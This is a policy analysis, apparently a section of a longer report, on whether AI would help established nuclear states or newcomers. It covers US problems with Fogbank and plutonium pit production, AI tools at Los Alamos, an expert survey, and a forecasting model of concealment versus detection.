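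The NNSA saw the danger early and had a sensible plan. It would practice in the pilot facility, consider a substitute material, and open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. But the new plant opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic and officials disagreed with the contractor over safety rules. The manager of the W76 program had no authority over the construction. Work at the pilot facility ran out of money in 2003 and only partly resumed. The NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before.

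In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished W76 was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to revive the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

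An AI model would have found little in the archive because so few records existed. It could have helped engineers interpret their trial batches, but only if the pilot facility had been running. GAO noted that the plant opened a year late and that the whole program was delayed by almost exactly the same amount.

AI could have helped most with the substitute for Fogbank. In 2000, Los Alamos's computer models were not good enough to show that another material would behave exactly like Fogbank. By 2007 the models had improved, and the laboratory expected to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. With better calculations in 2000, the program might have avoided Fogbank altogether. However, the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests, and better calculations would not have given the substitute a test record.

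GAO's audit also covered the B61 bomb, whose refurbishment shows the risk of relying on calculation. The NNSA assumed that computer analysis would be enough to design a component properly and that the physical test would then succeed, so it left no time for failures, and some tests failed. The program also spent $11 million trying to develop a new material, partly to meet a requirement from the 1960s that the military no longer needed. An AI model reading the old requirements might have prompted someone to question this one at the start. But the military took two years to formally drop the requirement after telling the NNSA it was unnecessary.

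### Whether weapons skill can disappear

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could lose the practical skill needed to build nuclear weapons. They made the case in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and at greater length in an academic study based on interviews with American weapons designers.

The designers explained that their computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, so somebody had to judge how far to trust each result. They had learned that judgment from older colleagues and from watching tests contradict their predictions. If a country stopped designing and testing, its experienced designers would eventually retire without successors who had learned the same way. The documents would survive, but anyone rebuilding the weapons would have to reinvent part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi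 concluded that nuclear weapons could in this limited sense be uninvented. As evidence, they noted that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer than the wartime American project to build a first bomb, even though the Soviet Union had stolen detailed information from Los Alamos and Britain had scientists who had worked there.

Some arms control groups dispute that Fogbank is a good example of lost skill, though it looks like one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO's audit showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that advocates of new warheads had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that old ones could not be maintained forever, but that production recovered once it got enough attention. Los Alamos titled its account of the episode "Lost Knowledge Regained."

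Both sides are partly right. Better management would probably have avoided the delay, but managers would have had much less to do if the people who knew the process had still been there. The United States lost the skill, and a well-funded organization with many good scientists recovered it within several years. A poorer program might have taken much longer.

Another, broader objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a country starting again would know that a bomb is possible and would have far better computers than the first designers did. North Korea built a bomb without any designers who had tested one before. Their argument is therefore more convincing for advanced warheads, whose owners need great confidence in untested changes, than for a simple first bomb.

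An AI model trained on designers' notes, calculations and interviews could preserve some of the reasoning behind this kind of skill. That would help the United States maintain its arsenal, but it would also help a disarmed state rearm. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Restoring production of plutonium cores

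The largest current bottleneck is making pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in today's arsenal between 1952 and 1989, when it stopped after an FBI raid. The NNSA now wants to make pits at Los Alamos in New Mexico and at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

| Project | Aim | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 30 cores a year | $1.9 billion for the main equipment project, expected to rise | December 2028 |
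| Savannah River main building | A second production plant | $23.5 billion, against an early range of $6.9 to $11.1 billion | September 2035, possibly later |
| Savannah River training center | Practice on copies of the plant's equipment | Estimate rose from $370 million to over $2 billion before a cut in requirements | Final design finished December 2025 |

Most of these figures come from GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). SRS Watch's *GAO* (2026), a post by a local watchdog group, quotes the audit's dates and earlier estimates for the Savannah River main building. The latest cost, which the NNSA set in October, is from ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

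The government's goals are more ambitious than this schedule. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. The goals were 100 cores during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. Since the Savannah River plant is not due until 2035, Los Alamos would have to make nearly all of those 80 a year.

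GAO attributes overruns on the NNSA's large construction projects mainly to poor management by contractors, poor work by their suppliers, and rising prices. Between 2023 and June 2025, the combined cost overrun on projects under way grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. Most of that came from a uranium plant in Tennessee, where frequent replanning had hidden how badly the work was going. At Savannah River, the NNSA has struggled to hire qualified design engineers.

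AI could ease that shortage by letting capable engineers from other industries do more of the design work. But design difficulties were expected to delay the final design review by only about six months, from March to September 2026. Even if AI had prevented that delay and every later step had moved up six months, the plant would still have been about nine years from completion. AI might help more by finding design mistakes before crews build them. That matters here because the NNSA now lets the project set its official cost estimate when the design is 60% complete, instead of the usual 90%, and start building before then.

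AI could also have warned managers that the schedules were unrealistic, but GAO already gives the NNSA this kind of advice. In 2020 it recommended a single master schedule for plutonium production, and five years later the NNSA still had not produced one. GAO reports that as of April 2026 there was also no full estimate of the lifetime cost of restoring core production. American managers can report bad news far more safely than Iraq's scientists could, and auditors publish the managers' failures. Even so, the NNSA has evidently been slow to fix problems it has been told about for years.

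### Whether the new cores are urgent

How much the shortage of cores matters depends on what the country wants them for. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2006 that most existing cores should last at least 100 years. They are now about 37 to 48 years old (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026, *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*). JASON's latest study, in 2025, again found that plutonium is aging slowly and that the present stockpile is not at imminent risk.

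Spaulding and Asplund argue that the study gives no technical reason to make 80 cores a year, let alone 205. Coghlan (2026), in *Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production “Special Study”*, goes further, saying that all future cores are for newly designed weapons. All three are critics of the program, and JASON recommended restoring some production capacity in case aging becomes a problem later. But the study makes a small, reliable plant easier to justify than a rush to build a large one. If the aim is only to keep existing warheads working, the United States has decades to solve its production problems, and AI that saved a few months would make little difference.

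### What the laboratories say about using AI

Los Alamos announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2025. By August, OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's leading models, was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories can use (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that researchers were using Venado to study how plutonium ages. Running the model on a government computer keeps classified questions away from OpenAI, but scientists can't use newer models until they are installed on the classified network.

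Los Alamos has a search tool called Terrier that uses AI to read and summarize classified documents and to point researchers to the ones relevant to their questions. By spring 2026 it covered more than two million documents, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). Terrier's manager said a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue everything by hand. That estimate shows how large the archive is, but not how much time the tool saves, because nobody would have catalogued the whole archive by hand.

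None of these announcements includes a measured gain, such as fewer months to finish a study or a lower cost per warhead. The laboratory's managers are enthusiastic, and the tools are probably useful, but a weapons laboratory has good reasons to advertise its progress and to keep the details secret.

Terrier should help most where earlier staff wrote things down. AI makes good records more valuable, but it can't replace records that nobody kept. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks, procedures and drawings that Rocky Flats left behind. Los Alamos says these records already help it make better decisions about producing cores. The program had no comparable archive for Fogbank.

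Los Alamos has the Rocky Flats records, but it can't hire people who already know how to make cores, because it is the only place in the country that makes them. Its training academy has taught nearly 1,000 people to handle nuclear materials since 2020. Practical classes have one instructor for every three students, and new workers then learn their specific jobs from mentors. AI could help trainees with the rules and written tests, but not with the hands-on practice.

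### Where data and expertise do help

The best reason to expect large gains in the United States is that its experts can check a model's answers. A first-time program has to trust an answer or test it at great expense. American scientists can often compare a calculation with the results of an old nuclear test, ask a colleague who has worked on the same warhead, or have a rival laboratory review it. This makes it safer for them than for anyone else to use a model that is sometimes wrong.

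The clearest example may be Los Alamos's work rewriting the programs that simulate nuclear weapons so that they run well on newer supercomputers. AI is good at this kind of work, and scientists can check the new version against the old version and the test record. Faster rewriting would free some very scarce staff for other problems. North Korea could use the same AI to rewrite its software, but it has only six tests to check the results against.

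Certification, the process of showing that a changed warhead is still safe and reliable, is harder to speed up. Some of it is analysis, but some depends on experiments that take years to arrange. Los Alamos finished one such experiment in 2025 after eight years of setbacks. That September, it carried out the first of a series of plutonium experiments that one of the lead scientists had worked on since 2016. AI may help researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but they will still want physical evidence, especially after cases like the B61, where tests contradicted the program's expectations.

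The United States is very strong in design and much weaker in production, and its designers are best placed to use AI. Mid-level programs might gain more because they have more gaps for AI to fill, but that argument overlooks the difference between design and production skill.

This mismatch limits what faster design can achieve. Officials expect to design and develop new warheads two to three times faster, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons program. Suppose, for illustration, that a design begun in 2026 took four years instead of ten, so it was ready in 2030 rather than 2036. If the warhead needed cores from Savannah River, the country still could not build it before late 2035, so finishing the design six years early would bring the weapon forward by about a year at most. A warhead that used cores from Los Alamos could arrive sooner, though in small numbers.

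AI is only part of how officials hope to produce warheads faster. The Los Alamos Study Group says they are also loosening rules on safety, security and construction, including the limit on workers' radiation exposure. If warheads arrive sooner, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed. A serious accident could also cause a delay longer than the time the looser rules save. In 2011 a mistake in handling plutonium at Los Alamos led to a shutdown of several years.

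The claim that mature arsenals gain most is therefore convincing for research and analysis but weak for finished weapons. The United States may well get more useful work out of a given model than any other nuclear program, but it will turn less of that work into warheads until its factories improve.

### Russia, China and Britain

Other long-established nuclear states publish much less about their work, and no public evidence shows how far AI has changed it. Russia is widely believed to have kept making replacement warheads after the Cold War. If so, its factory workers have stayed in practice, so it has less need for AI to help recover lost skills.

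China may have more to gain. It conducted only 45 nuclear tests, so its scientists have a stronger reason to get more out of limited data. Its arsenal is also growing quickly, from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in early 2025 by SIPRI's estimates, which suggests that production capacity limits China less than it limits the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China's main weapons laboratory had obtained American computer chips despite a long-standing export ban, though having the chips is little evidence of what the laboratory does with AI.

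Britain, which is designing a new warhead and works closely with the American laboratories, has similar trouble with construction. Its National Audit Office found in 2020 that three projects at nuclear sites, including a warhead assembly plant, were a combined £1.35 billion over budget.

### New weapons and larger arsenals

Faster design could lead to new types of weapon even if factories limit how many a country can build. If a small team can study an idea in a few months, instead of a large team taking several years, laboratories can offer political leaders more options, and some leaders will want to build them. The United States is already designing a new submarine warhead, the W93.

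Coghlan warns that new, untested warheads could reduce confidence in the arsenal or push the United States to resume testing. An AI model that made it easy to propose unusual warheads would create more reasons to test them. If the United States tested, Russia and China would probably follow, and China might learn more from each test because it has carried out so few.

Larger arsenals depend much more on production and politics than on design speed. The United States has 400 land-based missiles on duty. Giving each one a single new warhead would take more than 13 years at 30 new cores a year, or five years at 80, however quickly the warheads were designed.

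The United States could expand its deployed force much sooner by putting stored warheads on existing missiles than by making new cores. That decision is now mostly political, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. North Korea's arsenal is still growing, and it needs more fissile material for every warhead it adds. The United States already has thousands of warheads, and for the next several years AI is likely to affect how well it maintains them more than how many it has.

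## What an expert survey and a forecasting model say about who gains

No weapons program has published figures on how much AI has helped it, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Bajema and Zarka asked experts how AI would affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how easily states could hide a nuclear weapons effort as technology improves.

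### What the experts expected

Bajema and Zarka spent a year on their study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, with funding from a US Defense Department agency. They interviewed specialists, sent a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the researchers deliberately favored people who advise governments. The center released the study, dated September 2025, in January 2026.

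Its conclusion was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser," meaning that AI can speed up many parts of a program but doesn't let a weak program catch up with a strong one. Most respondents thought AI could help with nuclear simulations and design software if the user had good data. They expected 3D printing and robots to make ordinary components slightly easier to produce, but doubted either would help much with the most sensitive parts, such as plutonium cores. They thought AI might help staff find faults in an enrichment plant, though scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit how much.

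Many of the experts interviewed also said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. That is a fair description of Libya. It is less true of a good engineer who has moved into a neighboring field and needs to learn the basics, and helping such engineers is probably how AI would be most useful to South Korea or Japan.

Bajema and Zarka published no percentages, so "most respondents" could mean 55% or 95%. The samples were also small, and they were not random. Even in a random sample of 30 experts, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The survey is good evidence of what informed people found plausible, but it can't show how large the gains would be.

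### Strong states or newcomers

Bajema and Zarka give two answers about which states would gain most. In the main text, they report that the experts they interviewed expected the largest gains for states with strong technical expertise and plenty of resources. These states can build their own AI systems and train them on classified data. But in a table on nuclear weapons, they list only limited use for advanced nuclear states, which have already optimized their designs, and suggest that AI could matter more to countries newly seeking a weapon.

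Separating design from production removes part of the conflict. An advanced state may have little left to learn about design but still have trouble with production, as the United States does with plutonium cores. The nuclear table also lists predicting equipment failures and extending the life of old systems, which would be most useful to a country with old plants and weapons. A newcomer has more to learn about both design and production, but it can't use advice on running a plant until it has one.

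The question remains open because Bajema and Zarka also say that a well-resourced state could use its own AI systems to speed up work on better warhead designs. That is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced states have already optimized their designs.

The two answers may also rest on different comparisons. The main text mostly compares capable states with terrorist groups and poorly resourced states, whereas the table compares established nuclear powers with newcomers. South Korea is well resourced compared with a terrorist group and a newcomer compared with the United States, so it would gain more in both comparisons. Alternatively, the experts may have disagreed. The finding in the main text came from interviews, while the table seems to have come from the workshop. Without published numbers, nobody outside the project can tell how many people held each view.

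The table also lists limited use, at least for design work, for states without access to classified data, and most newcomers have no such data. The states with most to gain in design would then be those that have some weapons data and designs that still need improving. North Korea fits that description. A state that stole another country's data might fit it too, and Bajema and Zarka warn that theft will become easier as weapons programs put more of their records on computers.

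For biological and chemical weapons, the study found that mid-level actors would gain most, such as scientists who know the field but have never made a weapon. This gives some support to the argument that mid-level nuclear programs would gain most. But biologists and chemists can buy much of their equipment commercially, so they can test advice fairly quickly, while a mid-level nuclear program may have to wait years for a plant before it can do the same.

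### How well the survey has aged

The experts gave their answers in 2024 or 2025, when AI models were much weaker than they are in late 2026. Bajema and Zarka called those models prototypes and said their own assessment could change quickly. They thought AI's role could grow greatly if it gained control of capable robots, if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, or if AI began to advance science on its own.

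AI has since produced original results in mathematics and science, so the last of these has begun to happen. Robots have improved too, but nobody has publicly shown one doing the work of an experienced technician in a nuclear plant.

The experts' views on what AI can analyze are therefore the most out of date. Their doubts about whether AI can help with fissile material, classified data and hands-on skill are less outdated, because a stronger model does not provide uranium or another country's test records.

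Advanced states may also have lost some of the advantage that the experts expected custom AI systems to give them. Bajema and Zarka expected less wealthy states to rely on public models because building a custom one takes money, computing power and specialists. A state can now adapt an open-weight model instead, so the old nuclear powers' remaining advantage is mostly their records.

The experts may have underestimated even the AI available in 2025. Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear specialists can become complacent about AI because their field moves so slowly. Experts surveyed today would probably rate AI higher for analysis, but their ranking of states might not change much, since nearly all states can get better models than they could in 2025.

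### A race between hiding and finding

In a September 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog ask how likely a state is to begin a secret weapons effort without anyone noticing. They give would-be nuclear states a concealment score, which rises with AI, 3D printing and other useful technologies, and give inspectors and intelligence agencies a detection score. When the concealment score is higher, a secret effort will probably escape notice.

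Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50. Concealment then follows an S-shaped curve that climbs quickly and flattens near a ceiling of 120, because even excellent software can't remove the limits set by materials and physics. After *t* years, the concealment score is 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)), where *g* sets how fast the technology improves.

Detection rises in steps instead, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose this shape because governments have tended to improve monitoring in bursts after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret program, for example, led to the Additional Protocol.

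In the slow case, *g* is 0.23, so concealment at first doubles about every three years. Detection has reached 55 by the time concealment catches up, and solving 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23*t*)) = 55 gives *t* = 6.27 years. In the medium and fast cases, the same equations give about 4.4 and 1.1 years.

Allison and Herzog then turn the gap between the scores into a chance of detection, which never falls below 10%. The chance is about even when the scores are equal and changes steeply around that point. The authorities find about 98% of secret efforts when detection leads by 10 points, but only about 12% when concealment leads by 10 points.

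Finally, the model assumes that states start secret efforts at a combined rate of 5% a year, or half an attempt per decade. It uses this rate to calculate the expected number of attempts that go undetected in ten years. The last column adds "opportunism," meaning that more states try when hiding becomes easier.

| AI progress | Initial doubling time of concealment | Concealment overtakes detection | Undetected attempts in 10 years | With opportunism |
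|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Fast | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.44 |

An expected number of 0.40 means a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade, and 1.44 means a 76% chance.

A short calculation comes close to all the figures calculated without opportunism. Detection collapses abruptly when the scores cross, so nearly every attempt before the crossing is caught and about 90% of later ones escape. The number of undetected attempts is roughly the number of years left after the crossing, multiplied by 0.05 attempts a year and by 0.9. In the slow case, this gives 3.73 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.17.

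The shortcut also shows that the total can't exceed 0.45, even if concealment overtook detection on the first day. The fast case is already close to that limit, so even faster AI progress would barely change the forecast unless it also led more states to try.

### When more states try

Allison and Herzog model opportunism by letting the rate of attempts rise toward four times its normal level as concealment gets far ahead of detection. The increase represents two or three additional states that had held back for fear of discovery. In the slow case, concealment never gets far enough ahead for this to matter. In the fast case, it does so within a few years, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44.

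Most of the danger in the fast case comes from an assumption about how leaders will behave, and a smaller part comes from AI making programs easier to hide. Similarly, in the calculation for South Korea and Japan, one more state deciding to try mattered more than slightly better odds for the states already trying. Allison and Herzog say they chose the size of the assumed effect based on plausibility rather than precedent.

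Leaders would also have to know that they could hide a program, and they have no direct way to check. After Israel found and killed many of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025, a cautious leader might well assume that foreign intelligence could find a hidden program, even if it could not.

Allison and Herzog also test a large investment in detection, with big upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6. Without opportunism, it cuts the number of undetected attempts almost to zero in the slow case and from 0.26 to 0.13 in the medium case. In the fast case the number barely falls, from 0.40 to 0.39, because the upgrades delay the crossing by only about four months. With opportunism, the fast-case number falls from 1.44 to 0.90, which is still high. They conclude that if AI progresses that quickly, governments would do better to control the spread of the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting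 a bomb.

In the slow case, AI models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. The best models of late 2026 have already passed that point, so the medium and fast cases describe AI progress more accurately. They may not predict concealment more accurately, because nobody has measured whether a stronger AI model makes a secret enrichment plant harder to find.

### How much rests on judgment

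Allison and Herzog describe their model as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction. The scores of 20 and 50 do not correspond to anything an analyst could measure, but they strongly affect the results in the slow case. If concealment started at 10 instead of 20, it would not overtake detection until after the decade ended. The fast case would hardly change, with about 0.37 undetected attempts instead of 0.40.

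Some of the article's policy advice is also less well supported than it appears. Allison and Herzog recommend raising the minimum chance of detection, and write that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fast case. By their own formula, the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, which reduces the number by about 6%.

The 5% rate of attempts comes from giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program. Allison and Herzog compare this with the four major secret efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which amount to a rate of more than 11% a year. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began before 1991, the rate is about 6%.

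The match offers limited reassurance because one of the two remaining cases is Syria, which was far less advanced than the ten states behind the 5% figure. If less advanced states might also try, the combined rate should be higher than 5%, and every figure in the table would rise in proportion. The count also omits any programs that were never discovered.

### Why the model does not show which states gain

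Allison and Herzog give all states the same concealment score, so they cannot test whether AI helps Iran more than Libya, or Japan more than either. They also count attempts, not finished weapons, so their fast-case forecast would be 0.40 undetected attempts whether well-run industrial states or weak-institution programs made them. With hypothetical completion rates of 60% for the industrial states and 5% for the weak-institution programs, those attempts would lead to 0.24 new nuclear states if only the industrial states tried, and 0.02 if only the weak-institution programs did.

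The model also does not separate making a bomb from hiding the work, because Allison and Herzog treat better design and manufacturing tools as if they improved concealment too. That is reasonable for weaponization, which can take place in small laboratories that are hard to spot, but less convincing for producing fissile material. Montgomery points out that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and that heat probably helped reveal North Korea's enrichment site at Kangson. Better concealment would therefore most help a state that already had fissile material or could divert some from a civilian plant.

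In the model, detection can only improve. But inspectors have lost access to nearly all of Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025, so detection there has probably worsened in at least some respects. That would leave a smaller lead for faster AI progress to overcome.

The model also holds politics constant, and politics has changed since 2025. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence while the treaty system weakens. For example, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their 2026 review conference without agreeing on a final document. These trends could make more states want a bomb and make it harder for governments to agree on better inspections. Perry World House sees some hope in agreements about AI and nuclear weapons, because rivals may find it easier to cooperate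 on these than on traditional arms control.

### Whether governments can keep up

Unlike Allison and Herzog, Montgomery expects a small net effect because every advance sets off a reaction. Governments tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's program and again after uncovering the Khan network. By his account, countries also transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success.

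Allison and Herzog accept much of this history, and the steps in their detection score come from the same pattern of crisis and response. But they think general-purpose AI may improve so quickly that each response arrives too late. If a new inspection method takes five years to negotiate and introduce, a technology that doubles in capability every three years will roughly triple in that time. One that doubles every seven months will improve several hundredfold, unless it reaches a ceiling first.

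Past experience with detection software gives Allison and Herzog some support. Montgomery cites an experiment that used machine learning to search news articles for signs of weapons work and missed known cases. He concludes that off-the-shelf systems will not be enough, and that detection AI must suit the needs of the people who do that work. If so, a weapons program could use ordinary commercial models while inspectors waited for specialized ones. However, the experiment dates from about 2021, and today's general-purpose models would probably do much better at this task.

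### Whether AI comes with skilled users

Allison and Herzog also think Montgomery relies too much on the history of hardware. A state that buys a foreign centrifuge has to find people who can run it, whereas people all over the world already use general-purpose AI at work. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

Drone racing teaches skills very close to those of a military drone pilot, whereas using AI to write software or reports does much less to prepare someone to run an enrichment plant. Widespread use of AI makes it easy for a program to find people who can use a model, but it does not supply people who can build and run what the model describes.

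Bajema and Zarka also note that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams, and that separate departments may cooperate badly. This was a bigger obstacle when an organization needed specialists to build each AI tool. An engineer can now describe a problem to a general-purpose model in ordinary language and get working software back, which makes Allison and Herzog's reply stronger than when they made it.

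AI may become good at weapons-related work without anyone intending it. Companies pay for models that are good at mathematics, programming and science in general, and that ability carries over to weapons work, even though no company would pay for software that only a bomb program could use. In the centrifuge trade, by contrast, Khan's network had to find every customer and deliver every part.

Given these arguments, AI will probably overcome the problem of access and, in many countries, the problem of finding people who can use it. The other obstacles Montgomery identifies, such as poor government, weak motives and a lack of domestic manufacturing, remain. AI could therefore have larger effects than he expects in a country with capable engineers and working factories, but his forecast may still be right for a country like Libya.
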